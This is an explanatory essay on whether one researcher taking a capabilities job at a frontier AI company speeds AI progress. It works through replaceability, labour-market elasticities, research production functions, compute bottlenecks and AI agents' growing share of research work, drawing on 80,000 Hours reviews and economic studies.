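# Working on AI Capabilities at Large Technology Firms: The Career Choice and the Impact of One Researcher

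## The question and the steps in answering it

Capabilities research aims mainly to make AI systems able to do more. Safety research aims mainly to make them behave as people intend, or to limit the harm they can do. Much of both goes on at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable AI models. Google DeepMind is part of a large technology firm, while OpenAI and Anthropic are standalone companies. People who could get a capabilities job at a frontier company disagree about whether to take it. Some of the disagreement is moral, but a good deal of it is about how much the course of AI would change if one particular researcher stayed away.

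### The work and the workforce

Capabilities researchers usually specialise in one part of building a model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data, and researchers decide how large to make it and what to train it on. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program, and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Researchers design the tasks and a scoring rule that is hard to cheat. Others work on architecture (the layout of the computation inside the model), on finding, filtering and generating data, or on infrastructure, the software that keeps thousands of chips working on a single training run.

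A researcher's task might be to test an idea for a better optimiser, the rule that chooses each small adjustment to a model's internal numbers during training. They train pairs of small models that differ only in whether they use the old optimiser or the new one, and they repeat the comparison at several sizes. They tune both optimisers with equal care, because any new method looks good against a badly tuned old one. Then they plot each model's error against the computing power used to train it. If the new optimiser reaches the same error with, say, 10 percent less computing power, and the saving holds up as the models grow, the team may risk using it on the next large model. Improvements that let a model reach the same performance with less computing power are called algorithmic progress.

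Some of this work matters much more than the rest. For *Anonymous advice*, the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone worried about AI risk should take jobs that advance capabilities, and published the 11 replies without names. One adviser singled out work that makes large models cheaper to train, through better architectures, optimisers, low-precision arithmetic or hardware. The adviser thought this was the biggest category of work likely to bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The same adviser thought students need not worry, since the vast majority of their projects end up mattering very little.

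Headcounts for whole companies are easier to find than counts of researchers. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its employees in one quarter, or $107,000 per worker each month, according to Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*. These figures imply about 5,300 workers across all kinds of jobs. OpenAI's British arm had an average of 110 staff in 2025, according to Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*.

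For the number of capabilities researchers worldwide, one of the anonymous advisers used 6,000, roughly the number of authors who attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. That figure is old. It also includes many academics who never work on frontier models, and it may miss people such as engineers who speed up training runs at OpenAI but don't publish. If instead a third of Anthropic's workers do capabilities research, and five other companies each have as many capabilities researchers, the total is a little over 10,000. Both of those inputs are assumptions, and the total could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The illustrative calculation below uses 10,000.

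### Three positions

The first argument for joining a large firm is its resources. An idea about how to train a model is worth little until someone tries it at scale, and few organisations can afford to. In *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, named computing power, distribution and capital as its three requirements, and reported more than 9 million paying business users. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing for a public sale of shares, Anthropic has $131 billion on hand and commitments of roughly $800 billion for computing power. An academic with a good idea must wait for someone with that kind of budget to notice it, whereas an employee can take it to a colleague. If the employee's idea works, it goes into a product that millions of people use, and the firm learns from their use what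 to improve next. Later researchers build on the methods that succeed at that scale.

One of the anonymous advisers favoured the large companies for a different reason. This adviser thought the risk from AI depends mostly on whether the first two to five companies to build transformative AI (AI that changes society on a vast scale) can deal with one another in good faith. A capabilities researcher who improves those relations would then probably do good on balance. The adviser said that a 1 percent reduction in one company's estimate of the chance that a rival will betray it would justify the job, but a 0.1 percent reduction might not.

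The second position is that the choice hardly matters, because the field is so crowded that one more person adds less than earlier entrants did. The adviser with the NeurIPS figure reasoned that one more researcher is an increase of 1 in 6,000, in a field that already attracts billions of dollars. Another adviser thought that speeding up capabilities is bad, other things equal, but that the effect of one engineer or researcher "is usually small" and easy to outweigh. This position often comes with an argument about replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a person did not take the job. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, argues that many talented engineers want to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so if one person turns a job down, someone just as good will take it. Halberstadt was defending safety jobs, but the reasoning also applies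 to capabilities jobs. The two arguments are separate, because a researcher could be irreplaceable and still add little, or could add a great deal that a replacement would have added too.

Those who say "stay out" hold that the work speeds up something dangerous. One of the anonymous advisers argued that it reduces the time available for safety research. Suppose that making AGI safe takes 20 years without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, and that humanity has only 5 years between the first AGI and a catastrophe. Those 5 years are enough to solve half the problem. The other half takes 10 years of work before the first AGI, and every advance in capabilities brings that AGI closer. Another adviser disputed the premise that the field is crowded, describing AI as a small field in which the top researchers and engineers each account for a large amount of total progress. When such a person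 moves from capabilities to safety, capabilities research slows and safety research speeds up.

The two sceptical positions are more compatible than their adherents tend to notice. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against working at a frontier company partly because one extra researcher is unlikely to improve the odds of a safe outcome much. Both sides can therefore appeal to the smallness of one person's contribution. If it excuses a researcher who fears doing harm, it also weakens the case for joining to shape the technology. Whether 1 in 6,000 is a small amount depends on what it is a fraction of. The adviser who used that figure also believed that somewhat earlier AGI would reduce safety only a little, and much of the argument depends on that belief.

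### The 80,000 Hours review

80,000 Hours used the anonymous replies and later surveys for its career review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), which it revised heavily in August 2024. The review's verdict is "it's complicated". The organisation writes for readers who already want to prevent an AI catastrophe, so a reader who thinks faster AI is simply good would need a different starting point.

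80,000 Hours' advice depends on the kind of role. Some jobs aim directly at reducing risk: technical safety research, AI governance research, writing the company's policies for releasing models safely, and information security, which includes preventing theft of the trained models. 80,000 Hours thinks a person can do good in these jobs even at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall. The great majority of jobs, including sales, fundraising and human resources as well as capabilities research, mainly help the company succeed and so speed up AI. 80,000 Hours advises readers against all of these unless they trust the company's leadership enough "to feel awesome about them being a force for good".

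Capabilities jobs also differ in how much they hasten transformative AI. In 2024 the organisation judged that scaling up pretraining did the most, and that work after pretraining did less. In September 2024, a month after the revision, OpenAI released o1, a model that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and the other companies soon took the same approach. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that a researcher who takes a reinforcement learning job today would hasten transformative AI less than one who works on pretraining.

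These considerations lead to a rule of thumb, which is to avoid work "where a primary effect is to accelerate progress" toward transformative AI, at least until someone knows how to build it safely. 80,000 Hours calls the rule reasonable but not always decisive, because an unusually responsible company might do good by staying ahead of careless ones, and safety work can also speed up the field. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made models easier to control but also more useful. The organisation gives little weight to the argument that someone else would do the work anyway.

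The 2023 version was more favorable to capabilities work. 80,000 Hours then expected many capabilities roles, especially junior ones, to be harmless or even beneficial, and it listed the chance to shape a company's approach to safety as an advantage. It already warned against work on more efficient training. By August 2024, OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive and lost the struggle that followed, and several senior safety staff had resigned. In the revised review, 80,000 Hours says that the hope of influencing a company's culture probably shouldn't be a big reason to join.

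All of this predates 2026, when Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic. *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026) reported that he feared where the race was leading. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio called on others to leave. 80,000 Hours has kept the review's reading list up to date. The list now includes *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), which is about moving from a philanthropic funder to a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. That work is fairly different from making the model more powerful.

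The organisation's newer advice leans further toward other work. As of September 2026, 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* lists nine AI-focused career paths in its menu, including safety research, governance, security, advocacy and grantmaking. Capabilities research is not listed; the closest path is expertise in AI hardware. The organisation's advice to people already inside the companies is more urgent. *What should you do next?* says they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". Its examples are OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities, and former employees who went on to the UK government's AI Security Institute or to independent forecasting. Automation is one way such influence could disappear. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", which means having AI systems improve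 their successors.

### From a job to its effect

Average impact, marginal contribution and counterfactual impact are different quantities, and people who argue about this choice often have different ones in mind. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 capabilities researchers together produce one year of AI progress each year. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the average impact of a researcher is about 53 minutes of progress a year.

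The marginal contribution is what one more researcher adds, given everyone already at work. In a crowded field it is below the average contribution, because earlier researchers have taken the more promising problems and a newcomer competes with them for the same chips. Economists express this relation as an elasticity, here the percentage by which progress rises when the number of researchers rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity is 0.4, adding one researcher to a field of 10,000 yields about 21 more minutes of progress a year, measured at the field's current pace.

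Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. The company might have hired someone else if the new researcher had turned the job down. If the hire therefore adds only half a researcher's labour to the field, about 10.5 minutes remain. If other people would soon have made half of the resulting discoveries anyway, the figure falls to about 5 minutes.

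The same steps, written as a product, give the direct impact of taking the job:

**direct impact = share of the hire that is added labour × progress one added researcher makes × part that others would not soon have made × value of faster progress**

With the assumed figures, the product of the first three factors is 0.5 × 21 minutes × 0.5, or roughly 5 minutes of progress per year of work. The second factor depends on the person, and someone ten times as productive as the typical newcomer would bring the total to over 50 minutes.

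The first three factors determine the size of the effect, and the last determines whether it is good or bad. Being replaceable therefore reduces the good a researcher can do by exactly as much as it reduces the harm. Even 5 minutes is not obviously negligible. If faster progress reached all of the world's roughly 8 billion people, 5 minutes each would add up to about 80,000 person-years of living with the results sooner, whether they are good or bad.

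An elasticity measured across a whole field already reflects some duplicated effort, because finding the same thing twice adds nothing to the total. Multiplying it by a further discount for discoveries that others would have made can therefore count the same loss twice. This problem does not arise in the example, where the two figures are separate assumptions, but it can with real estimates.

Two more effects are added to the product. A researcher may change what the company does, and the job builds career capital, which is the skills, contacts, reputation and savings a person can use in later work. A crowded research field doesn't necessarily shrink either effect, so either could outweigh 5 minutes of progress, whether its impact is good or bad. One of the anonymous advisers would not be surprised if someone joined OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, made friends among the researchers, and came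 to believe that the risk is overblown without having heard an argument that would have persuaded them at the start.

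## Does taking the job add a researcher or displace one?

The calculation above counts only half of a new researcher's labour as added. The right share depends on whether the company would have hired someone else if the researcher had turned the job down, and on what that person would have done otherwise.

### The surgeon

Jeff Kaufman made an early version of the replaceability argument in his blog post *Replaceability* (2012). He imagined a surgeon who performs two life-saving operations a week for 45 years, about 4,000 in all. If she retires at 47, the hospital hires someone else and her 2,000 remaining patients live anyway. Her choice of surgery therefore adds only the difference between her results and her replacement's. If she would save 4,400 people over a career and the replacement 4,000, her choice saves 400 more lives, but if she would save only 3,600, 400 more people die. If the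 work is harmful, the effect is reversed, so a capabilities researcher who is worse at the job than the replacement would reduce the harm.

80,000 Hours made replaceability one of its key ideas when it started. The argument supported earning to give, or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the pay. Someone who takes a charity job displaces another charity worker, but a banker who gives away 30 percent of their income displaces one who would probably have given little. In *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, MacAskill (2014) gave replaceability as one of four reasons to consider lucrative careers, and defended even morally controversial ones against objections.

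80,000 Hours later played down the replaceability argument. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), its co-founder Benjamin Todd wrote that people were using the argument to dismiss both the harm done in bad jobs and the good done in useful ones. The argument shows only that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, and even half the harm of a very harmful job is a lot. Todd added that an employer may find no substitute at the same salary, and that the best candidate may be much better than the next. He apologised for the "misleadingly simple view" that 80,000 Hours had sometimes presented, which may have put people off jobs at valuable organisations, including its own.

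Todd returned to the subject in a podcast by Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020), *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*. He guessed that supply and demand cut a person's impact by about half on average, a figure Koehler called "suspiciously convenient". Todd's main reason for setting replaceability aside was that other uncertainties, such as how much good an organisation does, are much larger than a factor of two. That is sensible advice for comparing very different careers, but it is less helpful to someone who has already chosen between two options and wants to know the size of the effect.

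### Fixed posts and scarce talent

Suppose a company has money for exactly one more researcher. The best applicant would produce 100 units of work a year and the runner-up 80. If the best applicant accepts, the company gains 20 units, because it would have had the other 80 anyway.

The gap between the best two applicants depends on how unequal ability is, as well as on how many people apply. Robert Wiblin tested this with random draws in a spreadsheet for 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019). When ability followed a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap shrank as the pool grew and levelled out at about 0.3 standard deviations. When ability followed a log-normal distribution, in which most people are fairly close together and a few are far ahead, the gap widened as the pool grew, because a larger pool is more likely to contain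 someone exceptional. Wiblin was unsure which distribution fits real jobs. When he allowed for employers' mistakes in judging applicants, the differences shrank.

Frontier AI companies hire many people at a time, so each hire should be compared with the best applicant who was turned down. In Wiblin's log-normal model, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants was only a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. If a company is filling ten similar posts, the person who barely gets in is therefore almost completely replaceable. But if the best applicant declines, the company hires the eleventh and loses the whole difference between the two.

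Where talent is scarce, a researcher who takes a job doesn't displace another candidate. Ben Kuhn's blog post *Replaceability arguments are overblown* describes "threshold hiring" at firms such as the trading company Jane Street, which he says hires every qualified person it can find. Such a firm would hire both applicants in the example, so the better one would add all 100 units. In the podcast, Todd gave the example of a start-up that could use 1,000 employees but has only 50. Filling that gap may take years, and until then each qualified recruit adds to the start-up's staff.

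Todd weakens his example by assuming that managers' time limits the start-up's hiring. Under that assumption, a new recruit takes up time that managers would have spent on the next one, so the company in effect has a fixed number of posts each month. Recruits add their full labour only if the company runs out of good candidates before its managers run out of time to hire them.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in a comment on Kuhn's post that whoever sets the hiring threshold will tend to raise it as the sector fills up and lower it as people leave. A recruit who displaces nobody this year may therefore make it slightly harder for someone to get in later. On this view, the claim that each recruit adds a full researcher is more plausible over one year than over ten.

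### The labour-market formula

Most cases lie between those two models. Let d be the percentage by which employers increase the number of jobs when pay falls by 1 percent, and s the percentage by which the number of willing workers falls. These are the sizes of the elasticities of labour demand and supply. One more willing worker pushes pay down very slightly. Employers respond by creating posts, some existing workers leave for other occupations, and pay settles where the new posts and the departures together make room for one person. New posts and departures occur in the ratio d to s, so:

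**jobs added by one extra willing worker = d / (d + s)**

In the illustrative field of 10,000 researchers, with d and s both equal to 1, the newcomer lowers pay by 0.005 percent. Employers create half a post and half a person leaves, so the field grows by half a researcher, the figure used in the running calculation. At the average Anthropic staff cost of $107,000 a month, pay would fall by about $64 a year per researcher.

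80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014), by Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, explains that the formula describes an average, so it can hold even though no company changes its hiring plans over $64. If 1,000 extra workers change the number of jobs, one extra worker has a thousandth of that effect in expectation. Most extra workers don't affect the number of jobs, but occasionally one leads an employer to open a post.

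In O'Keeffe-O'Donovan's analysis, an extra applicant adds nobody where a cap fixes the number of posts, as with trainee barristers in Britain. An extra applicant adds less than half a worker on average where workers can easily move to other industries, and more than half where they strongly prefer their own field, as in charities. Both of these last two conditions apply to capabilities researchers, since many could earn well in finance or ordinary software but would much rather work on AI.

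The answer also depends on whether the market is defined as one company or the whole field. Rivals offer similar work, so labour supply to any single company is very elastic, and one more willing worker may hardly change that company's headcount. Supply to the whole field is less elastic. The running calculation measures progress across the field, so it should use the field-wide elasticity.

Good estimates for single occupations are rare, and they disagree. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan cites one study that put the elasticity of nurses' supply to individual hospitals at between 1.3 and 3.8, and a later one that put it at 0.1. If d is 1, those figures imply about 0.2 to 0.9 added jobs.

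*Are Graduate Students Rational?* (Blume-Kohout and Clack, 2013) studied American biomedical research around the years when the government doubled its funding, and found that a 1 percent rise in scientists' relative pay went with about 3.4 percent more students starting PhDs. *The Engineering Labor Market* (Ryoo and Rosen, 2004) likewise found that American engineering enrolment responds strongly to career prospects. If the whole workforce eventually responded as strongly as the biomedical students did, and d were again 1, an extra scientist would add only about 0.23 of a job. But a biomedical PhD often takes six years or more. In the meantime, supply can grow only through people who already have the skills, so a new scientist displaces fewer others. Someone who expects transformative AI within a few years should therefore use a higher figure than someone thinking about the next two decades,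 unless people can switch quickly from neighbouring fields.

*Recruitment of Foreigners in the Market for Computer Scientists* (2015), by John Bound and colleagues, provides the closest evidence on software. It models the American market from 1994 to 2004 and simulates what would have happened if firms could not have employed more foreign computer scientists than in 1994. By 2004, 7.0 to 13.6 percent more Americans would have worked in the occupation, but total employment would have been 3.8 to 9.0 percent lower. If Americans held about four-fifths of the jobs, each extra foreign recruit added roughly a quarter to three-fifths of a job, a range that includes one half. This is weaker support for one half than it looks, because Bound and colleagues could not estimate d from their data and assumed values of about 1.3, 2 and 4.

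Other work found less displacement. Raux's *Recruitment Competition and Labor Demand for High-Skilled Foreign Workers* used American data from 2010 to 2019 to challenge the view that skilled immigrants reduce demand for native workers. It found that employers wanted more foreign staff when competition for workers was intense, especially in computing. Bound and colleagues had suggested how such findings could coexist with displacement. If firms recruit abroad mainly during booms, nobody loses an existing job, but local employment grows more slowly than it otherwise would. Displacement in AI would be just as hard to see, because the people displaced would be those who never got an offer.

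All of these estimates predate AI systems that can do research. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan expected d to be low in knowledge industries because employers there cannot easily replace people with anything else. AI agents make that easier. A company might then add a research post but run fewer agents, so counting jobs would overstate the labour added.

Todd had estimated the number of jobs added at 0.2 to 0.8 in another comment on Kuhn's post, before the 2020 podcast. In the running calculation, that range gives about 2 to 8 minutes of progress a year, instead of 5. Todd also counts diminishing returns as part of replaceability, but the 21-minute figure already includes them, so they should not also lower the number of jobs added.

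### Where the displaced candidate goes

Taking a job rarely displaces only one person. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a software developer who takes a job at one charity. The runner-up goes to a second charity, whose second choice goes to a third, and each charity ends up with a slightly better developer.

The same thing can happen among AI companies. Suppose a newcomer who produces 100 units takes a job at company A. The person A would have hired, who produces 95, goes to company B. The person B would have hired, who produces 85, goes to company C, and C's original candidate, who produces 70, leaves the field. Company A gains only 5 units, but the three companies together gain 30. The newcomer's effect on the field is therefore the difference between their output and that of the person who leaves it.

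In the simplest case, the newcomer displaces one equally good candidate. If that candidate takes a post at a rival that would otherwise have stayed empty, the field gains a whole researcher, and the running figure rises from about 5 minutes to 10.5. If the rival would have hired someone else, that person is displaced in turn, and the chain continues until someone fills a post that would have stayed empty or leaves the field. The formula d/(d + s) in effect estimates how often such chains end in an extra job.

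When someone joins a company because it seems unusually careful, the next-best candidate may go to a less careful competitor. The careful company then benefits only by how much better the new hire is than that candidate, while the competitor gains a researcher it would not otherwise have had.

If the displaced candidate joins a start-up that builds products on other companies' models, they contribute little to frontier research, and the newcomer has mostly taken over work that would have happened anyway. If the start-up trains its own frontier models, the result is the same as if the candidate had joined an established rival.

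When the displaced candidate goes into safety research instead, capabilities research stays about the same size and safety research gains a person. Someone worried about AI risk would welcome this, but it is hard to count on. Todd pointed out that people freed from one job do other useful work only if they care about the same problems. Koehler added that they need an organisation to hire them, and organisations that lack managers may be unable to.

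A person who takes a safety job may also push another applicant towards capabilities, perhaps inside the same company. In its review of frontier AI companies, 80,000 Hours reports hearing that some companies have encouraged applicants for risk-reducing roles to try out for different ones.

If the candidate who would otherwise have been hired goes into finance or medicine, taking the AI job hardly changes AI progress. Its direct effect is then largely the work that candidate does in the other field.

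### Offers, fast hiring and pay

The same review calls replaceability a weak excuse for harmful work. 80,000 Hours argues that a job offer is a reason to think the person offered the job would do it better than the next candidate, and that high salaries and fast hiring suggest a shortage of talent. It also objects to the excuse on moral grounds that do not depend on how many people want the job.

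An offer is only modest evidence that an applicant would do better work than the person who would otherwise be hired. It shows that the company preferred this applicant, but Wiblin's model implies that people near the cut-off in a large hiring round differ very little, and interviewers can easily rank them wrongly. The evidence is much stronger when several companies are competing to hire the same researcher.

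Fast hiring is also ambiguous, because a company with money and work to do grows quickly whether it struggles to find people or has many good applicants. Halberstadt's observation that many talented engineers want to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind fits the second possibility, but it also fits a shortage if many people apply and few are good enough. A better measure would be how often a post stays empty after someone turns it down.

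Pay in 2025 and 2026 gives the shortage argument better support. Anthropic's workers cost an average of $107,000 each per month, and employees of OpenAI's British arm cost an average of £2.3 million each in 2025. The companies would be unlikely to pay this much if they could get equally good people for much less. However, these averages cover every kind of job, and a few enormous pay packages can raise them considerably. If part of the cost is company shares, it may also reflect a rise in the share price after people joined. And when rivals bid for the same researcher, pay goes up without any increase in the number of researchers.

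High pay is therefore better evidence that some skills are scarce now than that every hire adds a whole researcher. It seems reasonable to estimate that someone with rare experience of large training runs would add well over half a researcher over the next year or two. For a good generalist who only just meets the hiring standard, the figure could be well under half. Todd suggested in 2015 that candidates ask the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them. The answer may be more informative than any of the elasticities, although a recruiter trying to fill the post has a reason to make the candidate feel irreplaceable.

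## How much progress one more researcher adds in a crowded field

The next factor in the calculation is how much the added labour from a hire speeds up AI progress. The simplest estimate is the NeurIPS share of 1 in 6,000, from an anonymous adviser to 80,000 Hours. If progress rose in proportion to labour, the newcomer would add about 88 minutes of progress a year. The adviser was comparing this contribution with the good that someone worried about AI risk could do inside the field, and noted that the argument does not apply to large funders or whole companies.

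The share is right only if twice as many researchers would make twice as much progress. It also doesn't account for some researchers contributing far more than others, or for differences in their equipment. A NeurIPS author may have a handful of chips, while a researcher at a frontier company may have thousands. Another adviser said that an impressive result can persuade other people to spend more on similar research or on larger models. A researcher can then speed up the field by more than their own work does directly, which a headcount doesn't capture.

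A researcher's share also shrinks as the field grows. Staff numbers at frontier companies have grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022, according to data used in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). At that rate, a field of 10,000 gains one person roughly every hour. Someone who takes a job and displaces nobody therefore puts the field's headcount about an hour ahead of where it would otherwise be.

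### The research production function

Economists who study growth use a formula that allows for crowding:

**growth rate of technology = c × L^λ × A^(−β)**

L is the amount of research labour, c is a constant that sets the units, and A is the level the technology has already reached. For AI, A can stand for the efficiency gained so far from algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, measured by the cost of training a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

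The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the workforce doubles the pace of progress. λ is usually below 1 because researchers try the same ideas at the same time or wait for one another's results. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) use 0.6, though they know of no good evidence for that value. At 0.6, doubling the workforce raises the pace by only 52 percent.

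The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is above 0, each advance makes the next one harder. With Davidson and Houlden's central value of 0.25, every doubling of A slows progress by 16 percent unless the field adds researchers or computing power.

A 1 percent increase in L raises the pace by λ percent, so in this simple version λ is the elasticity to use in the running calculation. One more researcher adds λ times the average researcher's contribution. β affects how long that gain lasts, but not its size at the moment of hiring.

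The best-known measurements of progress per researcher come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. One of their cases was computer chips, on which the number of transistors has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, or grown by about 35 percent a year. Bloom and his co-authors estimated the number of researchers behind this growth by dividing the industry's research spending by the pay of skilled workers. By that measure, it took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971 to keep up the same rate of progress, so progress per researcher fell by about 7 percent a year. For the American economy as a whole, they calculated that research effort must double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

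The 18-fold figure describes the average chip researcher, so it doesn't show that one more researcher in 2014 added an eighteenth of what one added in 1971. The decline reflects both harder ideas and duplicated work. If λ is 0.6, 18 times as many people do only 5.7 times as much useful research. Harder ideas would then account for a 5.7-fold decline, and crowding for the rest. Bloom and his co-authors' data on chips cannot show how much of the decline comes from each.

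AI seems to require faster growth in research than chips did. Cunningham and colleagues draw on estimates that algorithmic efficiency, staff and computing power for experiments have each roughly tripled every year. Research inputs have therefore about doubled with each doubling of efficiency, whereas they grew by about 14 percent with each doubling of chip density. The comparison is rough. AI companies may have hired faster than the research required, simply because investors gave them the money. Estimates of efficiency growth also vary, by a factor of about ten among those Tadepalli uses.

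### Soviet mathematicians in America

Direct evidence on crowding is rare because nobody assigns extra researchers to fields at random. The collapse of the Soviet Union came close to doing so, and George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied its effects in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012). Soviet and American mathematicians had worked in near isolation from each other for decades and had developed different strengths. After 1992, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and many settled in the United States. American specialists in the areas where Soviet mathematics was strong suddenly had many new competitors, while Americans in other areas had few.

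Borjas and Doran used publication records to compare the two groups of Americans before and after the arrivals. The Americans whose work overlapped most with Soviet research became less productive relative to the others. They were also more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or stop publishing, and less likely to write a paper of exceptional influence. The newcomers' papers roughly offset the loss of American papers, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the arrivals had greatly increased the country's total output of mathematics.

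Taken at face value, this would put λ near zero, and one more researcher would add almost nothing. But university posts and space in leading journals could not grow quickly, so some of the loss came from people losing jobs to the newcomers. The running calculation already takes off one half for this displacement, so applying that discount to an estimate from the Soviet case would count some of the loss twice. Papers are also an imperfect measure of progress, and a theorem familiar in Moscow could be very useful to an American who had never seen it.

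AI companies can create research jobs much faster than universities can, and they don't need a journal's approval to use an idea. Chips are the resource that is hard for them to expand quickly.

### Computing power for experiments

Most ideas for improving a model have to be tested in experiments, and many of these experiments use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90 percent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. If a company's supply of chips is fixed for the year, a new researcher's experiments delay someone else's.

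Davidson and Houlden therefore add computing power, C, to the production function. They replace L with a research input, L^α × C^(1−α), where α (alpha) is the weight on labour. With α at 0.5 and λ at 0.6, a 1 percent increase in labour alone speeds up software progress by 0.3 percent, and their range is 0.15 to 0.6 percent. "Software" here covers every improvement that doesn't come from using more chips. They assume it accounts for half of recent AI progress, so the central figure for AI progress as a whole is closer to 0.15 percent.

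A company's budget gives another estimate of α. If a company divides its research budget well, the last dollar it spends on researchers should achieve as much as the last dollar it spends on chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that researchers' share of spending then equals α. They cite a 2024 estimate that pay for researchers made up about a third of the cost of training models. With a λ of 0.6, that gives an elasticity of 0.2 for software progress. Companies have since spent heavily on both pay and chips, so the share may have changed a lot.

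*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, reports interviews held in March 2024 with five researchers, all current or former employees of leading AI companies. Interviewers asked each to imagine a company with 30 digital copies of every employee, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This is 900 times as much labour, but the researchers guessed that AI would progress only 2 to 20 times as fast, which implies an elasticity of between 0.1 and 0.44.

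Most of the five researchers said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run, and one said experiments were already queuing for chips. The researchers disagreed about how much extra labour could ease this constraint, for example by designing better experiments or stopping unpromising ones early. Small experiments mostly take coding time, so more labour would allow many more of them, but some methods work only in large models. One researcher gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which may do nothing for a model as small as GPT-2. Another said that fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model for a particular purpose, needs little computing power and is limited by a lack of talent instead. A newcomer might therefore contribute more to fine-tuning than to pretraining.

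Five people from Forethought's own professional networks are a small sample, and their answers about a 900-fold increase may not apply to one extra person. If chips become a tighter constraint as labour grows, the first extra researcher adds more than the interviews imply. But the imaginary copies also think faster, which hiring can't achieve, and this biases the answers upward. Under Davidson and Houlden's central assumptions, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up software progress 2.8-fold, while making each researcher think 30 times as fast speeds it up 5.5-fold, because faster thinking involves no duplication.

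How much one more researcher adds depends a lot on how easily labour can substitute for computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is different from the elasticity in the running calculation. It is high if researchers can make up for missing chips by choosing experiments more carefully. If it is zero, labour and computing power work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis. When every taxi already has a driver, another driver adds nothing until the firm buys another taxi.

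Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of how easily labour and computing power can substitute for each other at frontier AI companies. In their baseline model, the two are strong substitutes. In an alternative model, which allows for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity of substitution is about zero, meaning that neither can make up for a shortage of the other. The results differ because the models differ in what counts as more computing power. A company with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many experiments of a fixed size, but no more than before if each experiment must also be ten times as large. Whitfill and Wu also had poor data on wages and on computing power for research.

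Newer papers have not settled the matter. Tadepalli takes a value of 0.61 from an existing economic model, varies it from 0 to 0.83, and applies it to the computing power that runs AI researchers rather than to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence on experiments inconclusive. They suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Someone considering a job could ask the hiring manager a similar question, such as how long the team usually waits for chips to run its experiments.

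Some evidence suggests that the shortage of computing power matters less than the Forethought interviews indicate. Davidson and Houlden report that AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress, expected to work only 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of their computing power. That implies an elasticity of about 0.2 for computing power, which leaves a larger role for labour. The high pay at frontier companies also suggests that an extra researcher there can get ideas tested, since companies would otherwise have little reason to pay so much.

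### Research by AI agents

A new researcher now joins a workforce that includes AI agents, which write code and run experiments with little supervision. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code staff added to its codebase in May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at the company added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

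Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because more code does not necessarily mean more progress. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much as they would have without AI, though the company believes the true figure was somewhat lower. Staff had reported a 50 percent gain in an earlier Anthropic survey. Outside Anthropic, a survey of technical workers cited by Cunningham and colleagues found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

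In July 2026, OpenAI said the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues think the company probably still spends much less on this than on staff and experiments. As the share grows, new employees will compete for chips with AI agents as well as with colleagues.

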